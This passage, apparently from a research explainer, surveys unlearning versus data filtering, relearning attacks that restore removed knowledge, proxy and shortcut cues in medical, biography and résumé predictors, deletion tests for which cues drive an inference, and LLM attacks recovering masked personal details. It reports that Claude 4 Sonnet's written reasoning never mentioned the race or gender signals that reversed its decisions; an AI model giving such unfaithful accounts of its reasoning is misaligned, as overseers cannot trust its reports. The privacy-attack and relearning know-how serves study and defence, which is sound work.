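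One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second distance usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance shows which is correct. The researchers made the distances imprecise and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model needed many statements to locate each unknown city, and it saw 5,045 for each.

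Afterwards, the researchers asked the model which city the label stood for. The training statements had not included that question, and the prompt contained no distances. The model named the right city 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for picking one of the five at random. It could also answer questions that required a further step, such as which food is common in City 50337. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and did not let it reason in writing. The first model therefore seems to have worked out the city during training, not when it answered.

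This is the same problem as in Marion's case, except that the hints are in the training data and there are thousands of them instead of twenty. A developer would have to recognize the whole class of statements as hints, even though none of them names Paris.

The ability was unreliable, even though the experiment made the task easier than a realistic one. The model was trained only on relevant statements that all used the same label for the city, whereas real hints about a censored fact are spread among billions of unrelated documents and phrased in many ways. On another task, the model had to work out that its training examples came from a mixture of two arithmetic functions, and it beat the baseline but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5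 on all four tasks they compared, and models have improved a lot since, so the failure rates from 2024 are a weak guide to current ones.

The filtered biology models are some evidence in the other direction. They trained on hundreds of billions of tokens that still included much ordinary biology, yet they did not infer enough of the missing knowledge to beat chance on the harder version of the test. This may be partly because the filter was crude. It dropped any document with two suspicious terms, which probably removed many hints along with the facts. A filter that removed only documents stating a fact outright would leave more hints, and a larger model might infer more from them.

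### Knowledge removed and knowledge hidden

A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold it in a form the question no longer brings out. To tell which, researchers train the model a little more and check whether the answer comes back.

The meaning of the result depends on whether the retraining text contains the forgotten knowledge. If it does, any model will eventually learn it, so the test is whether the unlearned model learns it faster than a model that never had it. If it doesn't, and the model recovers the answer anyway, the weights must still have held the knowledge after unlearning.

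*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a test of the first kind. The researchers retrained several models on text that included the removed topic and counted the steps until each model predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| How the developer removed the topic | Steps to recover | Tokens on the topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU after training | at most 50 | 13 million |
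| Mild filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Localization during training | 350 | 92 million |

Localization, the proposed method, steers the unwanted knowledge into a separate group of weights during training so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. The model unlearned with RMU recovered the unwanted knowledge about seven times as fast as the strictly filtered model, which suggests that RMU left much of it in place.

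Other comparisons also found that filtering withstands retraining better than unlearning does, but by different margins. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), restoring medical knowledge to models with 1.8 billion parameters took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after a filter that removed individual tokens. The gap widened as models grew. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as the unlearning methods they compared. In *DETER* (2026), which studied models with up to 1 billion parameters, filtering combined with suppressing medical knowledge throughout training more than doubled the resistance to retraining compared with either filtering alone or RMU.

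These figures apply to an attacker who has plenty of text on the removed topic and wants the model to master it. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting that text may be the main obstacle, because the biology dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make. But an attacker who already has a text stating that Claire lives in Lyon doesn't need to retrain a model on it. For a single personal fact, the retraining that matters is therefore on text that does not contain it.

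Unlearning also often fails that test. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, describes models that regained some of their unlearned biosecurity knowledge after training on harmless general-purpose text. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of the removed topic did not increase. This is the clearest evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out of the models and that circuit breaking had only hidden it.

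Researchers disagree about which harmless text is most likely to bring a deleted fact back. The BLUR researchers concluded that it is text on a related topic, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect to the text's form. Training on text about different people in the same format restored the forgotten facts, while training on text about the same people in a different format did not. If form is what matters, a developer who deletes Claire's city and later trains the model on question-and-answer pairs about where other writers live could accidentally restore that fact.

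One explanation is that unlearning makes a small, reversible change on top of intact knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks in which researchers can trace how the weights represent each logical clause. After the researchers erased one clause and trained the network on unrelated clauses, the weights moved almost straight back along the path of the erasure.

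An edit to a single secret can be equally shallow. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited different parts of a model so that it stopped producing a secret, then retrained it on that secret. The edited model produced the secret again within one to three training steps, compared with two for the unedited model. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that had never seen a short secret might also learn it quickly. The stronger evidence is that a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, still detected the memorized secret perfectly after the edit.

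A model's failure to recover a fact after retraining doesn't always mean the fact was deleted. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports retraining tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions, and the one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely lowered their accuracy. A version can also fail to recover because unlearning has severely damaged its general abilities. The test is therefore informative only if the model first lost the fact and still does well at everything else.

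Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their curvature edit passes this test. They expect that further training would probably bring the memorized passages back. The fall in recitation to 3.4% therefore shows how much the edit suppressed, but perhaps not how much it removed.

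## One strong proxy in a trained predictor

Suppose Claire never names her city, and no model has memorized anything about her, but she mentions her season ticket at Olympique Lyonnais, Lyon's football club. A reader can still guess that she lives in or near Lyon, because most season-ticket holders live near the stadium. The ticket is a proxy, a feature that correlates strongly with an attribute without stating it. Unlike the statement "I live in Lyon", the ticket would lead a reader to guess wrong about fans who travel in from Geneva.

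Proxies matter most in predictors, which are models that a developer trains on many examples to give one kind of answer, such as a diagnosis or an occupation. Training strengthens any feature that correlated with the right answers, even if the developer would not accept it as a reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions such as real use. People want a medical predictor to give a diagnosis, but not to reach it by a shortcut, such as inferring that a patient probably has pneumonia from which hospital took the X-ray.

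A trained model may not use every predictive cue in its training data. For example, if every X-ray of a sick patient in the training set has a small star in one corner and a small circle in another, a model may learn only the star. If someone then erases the star from new images, the model has to guess, even though the circle is still there. A second model, trained on images without the star, would learn the circle and do as well as the first did with the star.

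### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without it (0.5 for guessing).

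More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. As a result, a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH X-ray had an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two. When tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital can't help, it scored only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

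To isolate the effect, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the hospitals. They trained a new network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
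| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the inflated score disappeared. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The hospital itself was still easy to recognize from the images. Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But the network didn't need the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 out of 49 regions each indicated NIH with at least 95% certainty. (These are not 36 independent cues, because such a network computes each region's score from a wide area around it.)

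Erasing the tokens and retraining, which Zech and colleagues did not try, would probably have changed little, because so much else in the images also identified the hospital. Equalizing the pneumonia rates across hospitals made all of these cues useless for predicting pneumonia.

This remedy works only for proxies the developer has thought of. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department stored its images with inverted colors. A developer who balanced only the hospitals would leave this proxy in place.

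Another proxy is the direction the X-rays pass through the chest, since staff usually take front-to-back images of patients too ill to stand. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that training a network to ignore this direction improved its results at outside hospitals.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A drain is strong evidence of a pneumothorax, but it doesn't help find the untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones.

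In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors, noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain, and then labeled the test images by whether a drain was present. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated.

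The researchers compared two groups of patients and did not erase any drains, so 0.77 is not an estimate of how the network would do on the first group with the drains painted out. The pneumothoraces without drains may also have been smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence of reliance on drains. It reports that a model's confidence in a pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, both in patients with the condition and in patients without it. In the second group, a larger pneumothorax can't explain the difference.

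The network also used cues other than the drain. If the drain had been its only cue, the AUC for cases without a drain should have been no better than 0.5.

### Names and pronouns in biographies

"She" indicates a person's gender but is only a proxy for her occupation. It makes "nurse" more likely and "surgeon" less likely because most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which named the occupation, and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest.

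The researchers first left the trained classifiers unchanged and edited the test biographies, removing first names and swapping words such as "he" and "she". The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the classifier. The other predictions presumably stayed the same because the description of the person's work was enough to determine them. The effect still mattered in some occupations. The simplest classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of those it recognized.

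The researchers then deleted first names and eleven gendered words from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the gaps between men and women narrowed. But the classifiers still tended to do worse on women in occupations with few women, and on men in occupations with few men. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

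Some information about gender had survived the deletion. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, new classifiers predicted gender from the edited text with an accuracy of 65.5% to 68.2%, against a base rate of 50%. The most useful words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The retrained neural network also gave "women" more weight than the original network had when combining the words of a biography, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute for the pronouns. (A word can have a high weight without changing the prediction, so this evidence is weaker than a deletion test.)

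The deletion failed partly because the list was too short. "Husband" and "mother" usually reveal gender about as plainly as "she" does, and a longer list would have included them. But the researchers also found that words throughout the vocabulary correlated with gender, and they judged it infeasible to delete them all.

A developer who cleans the training data also has to clean the text given to the model later. When the researchers gave the retrained network biographies that still contained "she", it put a lot of weight on the word, although the word had not appeared in the retraining data. The network used word vectors computed beforehand from other text, and those vectors already linked "she" to related words.

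### Race in medical images

Patients' race is a contrasting case. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally can't tell from an image. On X-rays, the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals outside the training data. The researchers looked for a feature that could explain this but did not find one. The table includes two results from an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021).

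| What the model received | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body-mass index together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, mainly bone, dimmed | 0.95–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with any one ninth blanked out | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of a chest X-ray | 0.60–0.88 |

The tests used different datasets and racial groups, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the overall pattern resembles Marion's case, since no part of the image was necessary and most parts were nearly sufficient.

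Covering one spot doesn't remove the cue, whatever it is, but this doesn't prove that the inference is diffuse. A single cue, such as a slight difference in exposure or processing, could be spread over the whole image, and blanking one ninth would leave it in the other eight. Gichoya and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because prediction also worked among images from one hospital or one type of equipment.

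The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly to other institutions, and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients.

The work on race also shows how easily a cue that is available to a model can be mistaken for one the model uses. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything but its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to use cues about race in their decisions. The experiment shows only that such cues were available to the last layer. The original last layer may have ignored them.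 To test that, researchers would have to change the cues and check whether the diagnosis changes.

### Résumés without names

Language models that screen job applicants raise the same problem, because a résumé can reveal a candidate's race without stating it. Many audits use pairs of résumés that are identical except for a name suggesting a Black or a white candidate. Deleting the names makes the two résumés the same, so removal is guaranteed to work in these audits, but real candidates' résumés differ in many other details.

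In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested one such detail by adding a line about membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). They told the models not to discriminate and described the employer using text from Meta's careers page. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. Across this test and another difficult one, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates reached 7.6 percentage points.

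The college line is a dominant cue here because the researchers made it the only difference between the résumés. A screening company could delete colleges from real résumés, but other details might still indicate race, and an employer may want to know where a candidate studied.

Removing a suspected cause from the prompt did not work either. The bias favored Black and female candidates throughout the study, and the researchers suspected that the description of Meta was causing it because the description praised diversity. They cut the diversity phrases, but the bias stayed about the same. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases where changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

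Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models' activations. Using a separate set of synthetic texts, they computed the average activations for Black and for white candidates and took the difference between the two as the direction that represents race. If **u** is that direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit replaces each activation **v** with

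**v** − (**v**·**u** − b)**u**.

If one group's average along the race direction is 3 and the other's is −1, the midpoint is 1. The edit moves every activation to 1 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every word.

After the edit, the bias was below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with the colleges, and usually below 1. The researchers had found the race direction from names, so the drop in bias on the college test is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and not just responding to its prestige or location. The edit also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

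Deleting names removes one of the ways a model can learn a candidate's race, while the edit changes a representation that both names and colleges affect. The edit requires access to the model's activations, so the researchers could apply it only to models with openly available weights. They also tested only two racial groups and two genders.

### Why a retrained model finds another proxy

The usual way of training a neural network can leave a useful feature unlearned. Each training example pushes the weights in proportion to the remaining error. For a standard two-class classifier, that error is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The error falls from about 0.5 at the start to 0.01 once a strong proxy has raised p to 0.99, so a second proxy in the same examples then gets about one fiftieth of the original push.

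*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with two classes of points in a plane. At first, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned to use both coordinates. A slight shift of the points made them separable by their horizontal position, and the network then ignored their vertical position. It still did so when trained for longer or with other common methods.

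If someone erased the horizontal coordinate, the second network's predictions would be no better than chance. A new network trained without that coordinate would receive the full training signal for learning the vertical one. The removal would therefore seem to work at first but fail after retraining if the vertical coordinate also separated the classes well.

Photographs often contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested existing remedies on UrbanCars, images in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. It found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, both on UrbanCars and on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Conversely, *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model relied less on the background when the training images also contained watermarks as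 a second shortcut.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) describes another way that fixing one shortcut can do harm. In a simplified linear model, the car, the background and the object each have a weight. The background and object weights are added if they match the car and subtracted if they don't, and the prediction is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the weights are 2 for the car, 1.5 for the background and 3 for the object. A developer can reduce a shortcut's weight to zero by randomizing the shortcut in the training images and retraining the model.

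| Image | Nothing neutralized | Background neutralized | Object neutralized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both match the car | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Only the object misleads | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Neutralizing the background makes the model fail on images where only the object misleads, because the background had helped outweigh the object. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that neutralizing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. Neutralizing only the object is enough to get all four kinds of image right, so a developer who can fix only one shortcut should choose the stronger one.

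The object's weight in this example is 3 both before and after the developer neutralizes the background. More errors on misleading objects after such a fix therefore don't prove that a model relies more on objects than it did before. Gradient starvation predicts a real increase in reliance, which Alavi's model leaves out. Simulations of the linear model matched its predictions closely, and Alavi reports the same pattern of gains and losses in deep networks.

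### Removal before and after training

The counter-claim that deleting one cue can be enough can therefore be about a trained model or about the data. If someone deletes a cue from a trained model's input and accuracy falls to the base rate, that model could not use anything else in the input, but the data may still contain a substitute. To find out, a developer has to train a new model on data without the cue and see whether it does better than the base rate.

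Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that seemed to matter most to a trained network, and its AUC for predicting race fell, in the worst case to 0.67. When they trained networks on images with one ninth blanked out, the AUC was still 0.90 or more. The two tests covered different areas, so the comparison is not exact, but the first result alone could have suggested that race was visible in only a few places.

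Which version matters depends on who might draw the inference. Claire edits comments that existing models will read, so she can test her edits on those models, though someone could later train a predictor on text edited in the same way. A hospital or an employer that plans to retrain its own model needs the second version. Equalizing the pneumonia rates worked for the hospital proxy even in this harder test, in which Zech and colleagues trained new networks on the balanced data. Karvonen and Marks edited models whose weights stayed fixed, so their result doesn't show whether the bias would stay low if a developer trained the models further.

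## How to tell whether one cue carries an inference

The sentence "I live in Lyon" reveals Claire's city, but her other comments might also reveal it on their own. The most direct test is to delete the sentence, ask the model again and compare the two answers. Researchers who study why models make particular predictions have long run such experiments, and their measures also work for unwanted inferences.

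### Deleting a cue and keeping only that cue

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures of how much a passage matters to a model's answer. Both start from the probability that the model gives its answer after reading the whole text:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the passage)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(passage alone)

The second name is confusing, because a low score means that the passage is sufficient.

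In the worked example, the model gives Lyon a probability of 98.8% with all of Claire's cues, 29.2% without her sentence, and 95.7% with only the sentence. The sentence therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.03. The table also gives the scores for the other invented posters, including the one who lives in Lyon or Lille and mentions a sister in the other city.

| Text | Cue tested | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
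| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claire, one plain statement | The statement | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Marion, twelve hints | One hint | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Two remarks about a sister | One remark | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claire, address posted twice | One copy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sofia, four graded cues | The profile line | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Comprehensiveness is a better guide than sufficiency to whether deleting one cue will work. Neither remark about the sister is useful by itself, so each has a poor sufficiency score, but deleting either one brings the model down to the base rate of 50%. A comprehensiveness score has to be compared with the largest possible loss. For Claire, that is the drop from 98.8% to the base rate of 10%, or 0.89. Her sentence accounts for 0.70 of this, and her five hints account for the remaining 0.19.

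In the last two rows, both cues score close to zero on both measures, so each cue is enough by itself, and the rest of the text is also enough without it. The scores don't show how much of the rest must also be deleted. Claire can hide her address by deleting one more copy, but Sofia has to delete two more cues to bring the probability of Lyon below one half, and all three to reach the base rate.

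### Deleting cues one after another

To fix this, the editor removes the strongest remaining cue, asks the model again, and repeats this until the model does no better than the base rate. The next table shows the probability of Lyon after each removal.

| Text | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claire, one plain statement | 98.8% | 29.2% | 24.1% | 19.6% | 15.8% |
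| Marion, twelve hints | 98.9% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| Claire, address posted twice | 99.9% | 99.9% | 10% | – | – |
| Sofia, four graded cues | over 99.99% | 99.2% | 69.1% | 23.2% | 10% |

The curve for Claire's statement drops steeply right away, then flattens. The curve for the duplicated address stays level until the last copy is removed, then drops all the way. Sofia's curve falls in a few large steps. Marion's declines slowly and reaches 10% only after twelve removals.

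If the model outputs probabilities, log-odds are better to plot because they show how much evidence each removal takes away. On that scale, Marion's curve is a straight line, and the first step in Sofia's curve is the largest.

Many models give only an answer, which for a single text is either right or wrong. An editor can then ask the question many times, or a researcher can plot accuracy over many texts. But averaging over texts can be misleading. Suppose four posters have named their city once, twice, three times and four times, and have left no other cues. If the mentions are removed one at a time, each inference fails abruptly when the last one goes, but average accuracy falls evenly, from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and roughly zero. This looks like a diffuse inference, although each inference rests only on explicit mentions of the city. Recording how many removals each text took is safer.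 DeYoung and colleagues also delete words in stages, from the top 1% to the top 50%, but they average the losses into one score, which discards the shape of the curve.

The strongest remaining cue can be hard to find. If the editor ranks cues by what happens when each one is deleted, both copies of the address look worthless, because deleting one leaves the other. Ranking cues by what each reveals alone makes both remarks about the sister look worthless, because they are informative only together.

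*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that avoids both problems. It masks the parts of a text one at a time, each time choosing the part whose removal lowers the model's score least, until every part is masked. It then restores the parts in reverse order until the score passes a chosen threshold. The restored parts are a small set that is sufficient on its own. The procedure then masks this set in the original text and searches the rest for another, repeating this until the remaining text no longer passes the threshold.

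With a threshold of 50%, it would find one set in Claire's comments, containing only her statement. The duplicated address would give two sets of one copy each. Sofia's profile line and her caption would each be a set, and her tram line and regional word would form a third. Marion's twelve hints would fall into three sets of four. The two remarks about the sister would form a single set at any threshold above 50%, because the model needs both.

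Carter and colleagues prove that masking every set they find makes the model change its decision, unless the sets cover the whole input. Deleting only one cue from each set may not be enough. If Marion deleted one hint from each of her three sets, the nine remaining hints would still give a probability of 94.5%. Any four hints pass the threshold, but the procedure reports only sets that don't overlap, so it misses other sufficient sets. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the same limit with a review in which "tastes" and "good" are sufficient together, and so are "tastes" and "refreshing". A search for sets that don't overlap finds only one of these pairs because both contain "tastes". Deleting "good" leaves the other pair in place, whereas deleting "tastes" breaks both.

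The search also takes about 5,000 questions to the model to find the first set for a 100-word text, so an editor will usually want to work with phrases or sentences instead of single words.

### Where to stop

Carter and colleagues stop when the model's score falls below the threshold for a decision. In Claire's case, that happens after one removal, which lowers the score to 29%. This is often too early for an unwanted inference, since a stalker can act on a 29% chance. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a stricter rule, under which a set of features is necessary if averaging them out brings the prediction within a small margin of the model's average prediction with no features. By this rule, Claire's statement is only part of the necessary set, so the editor would also have to start removing the hints.

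The base rate has to come from asking the same model the same question. A good way to estimate it is to give the model comments by other forum members and count how often its answer happens to be right for Claire. Asking with no text is simpler but gives a worse estimate, because it leaves out what the model could infer from the forum alone.

The margin of error depends on the number of texts tested. With 100 texts and a base rate of 10%, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 6 points in either direction, so a result of 14% is compatible with full success but doesn't prove it. With 400 texts, the margin is about 3 points.

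If the base rate is already above the threshold, there is no cue to find. Carter and colleagues note that their procedure returns no sets when the model would make the same decision about an average input. For example, if a model answers "United States" for every Reddit user, no deletion from an American's comments will make it answer incorrectly.

### When the deletion itself changes the answer

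A model may answer differently after a deletion because the evidence is gone or because the input is now unlike its training data. The second effect can be large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ordinary photographs with the average color. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the information the task required, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

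The same problem occurs with text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If a tester replaces the word with a mask symbol that never occurred in training, the model still produces a probability, but one that depends largely on its random starting weights and its settings. A comprehensiveness score computed from that probability would partly measure the effects of those weights and settings.

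How words are removed matters too. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of two language models in five ways. Putting a mask symbol in the gap and blocking the model's attention to the removed words reduced accuracy the least. Closing the gap reduced it by up to 4.7 points more, and replacing the words with zeros by up to 10.5 points more.

The main remedy was to train the models on extra copies of each text with most of the words removed at random. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the models handled texts with gaps much better. Comprehensiveness scores also fell. On one set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the same search for the most important words gave an average score of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models trained on texts with gaps. Because these are different models, the difference doesn't measure the error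 precisely, but it suggests that much of the apparent effect of deletion can come from unfamiliar input.

An editor who uses a chatbot through a website can't retrain it, but replacing "I live in Lyon" with something like "I live in a city" at least keeps the text natural. The editor can also delete random passages of the same length as a control and check how much the answer changes. When DeYoung and colleagues did this with film reviews, deleting words that a standard method had rated as important lowered the model's confidence by 0.19 on average, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.06. Some of the random words will have been real evidence, so the 0.06 drop isn't entirely an artifact of deletion. But if deleting a cue changes the answer no more than deleting random words does, the editor hasn't shown that the cue matters.

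### Deleting and training again

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a general method called remove-and-retrain. The researcher trains a model, ranks the parts of each input by importance, and blanks out the top 10%, 30% or more in both the training and the test data. The researcher then trains new models from random weights on the altered data and measures how much accuracy they lose. Five training runs at each level show how much of the variation is due to chance.

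A test of the method used invented data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the answer. The ranking was deliberately the worst possible, so the 12 unrelated features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those features had been important, probably because the fitted model had been using them to cancel noise that all 16 features shared. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until removal reached the four related features.

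Retraining removes the problem of strange inputs, but the new model can learn a substitute for the deleted cue, as happened with the gendered words in biographies. So if accuracy doesn't fall, the cue may have been irrelevant, or other cues may have replaced it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when cues are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Combining retraining with sequential deletion can find such substitutes. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes a version that re-ranks the remaining words after each round. Once the first copy of a cue is masked, the second becomes important, and the next round removes it. Retraining after every word would take too long, so each round removes a fixed share of the words, and the method can miss some redundant cues.

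The shape of the deletion also affects the result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) erased half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the erased pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Both deletions were random, made without regard to what a network relies on. Scattered deletion leaves neighboring pixels that show almost the same thing, while a rectangle removes the neighbors too. The paper also found that blurring a map of important pixels improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add any information about the model.

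Deleting the whole paragraph around a cue will lower the accuracy of an inference more than deleting the cue alone. This may protect the writer better, but it doesn't show that the cue was dominant. To test one cue, an editor should delete the shortest phrase that contains it.

### Remembering a text and inferring from it

A model that fills in a masked name may have worked it out from the rest of the text or learned it from the original during training. Deletion tests can't distinguish the two, because the model can still produce the name in both cases. Ochs and Habernal (2026) argue in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* that published attacks on redacted text overestimate the risk for this reason.

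One criticized attack used GPT-3 to name celebrities from redacted biographies, and it correctly named 59% of them. The biographies were rewritten Wikipedia articles, and GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia. Another attack used versions of GPT-2 further trained on the original documents. These models filled in up to 18% of the masked names in a set of human-rights cases. Models trained only on the redacted documents filled in none, which is good evidence that the successful models had memorized the names.

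To rule this out, Ochs and Habernal looked for texts that their attacking model was unlikely to have seen. They found 28 Czech court announcements from 2018. The courts remove links to such files within 30 days, but the files had stayed online. They also collected transcripts of 41 YouTube travel videos, each with fewer than 100 views, uploaded after OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They masked names, places, organizations and similar details with Presidio and had gpt-oss-120b make three guesses for each masked detail.

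| | Court announcements | Travel videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masked passages | 805 | 1,120 |
| Recovered exactly | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| Highest rate in one document | 36% | 52% |
| Documents with nothing recovered | 11 of 28 | 10 of 41 |

Memory of the passages is unlikely to explain these successes, at least for the videos, so a model can recover some masked details without having seen the text. But many of the successes don't support the aggregation thesis. The model recovered about two of the 243 masked names in the court documents, and it could do this because Presidio had left the same name readable elsewhere in the document. In the videos, most of the recovered names were those of public or religious figures such as Buddha, and the model never recovered the name of a video's creator.

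The percentages may be too low or too high. A guess counted only if it matched the original exactly, so "New York City" and "NYC" were wrong when the masked words were "New York". But a model that always guesses a common name will sometimes be right by luck. For the Czech documents, the model often guessed Jan Novák. Nobody in them had that name, but if someone had, the guess would have counted as a success. The researchers also used only one prompt, and they machine-translated the Czech texts into English, which may have affected both the masking and the guesses.

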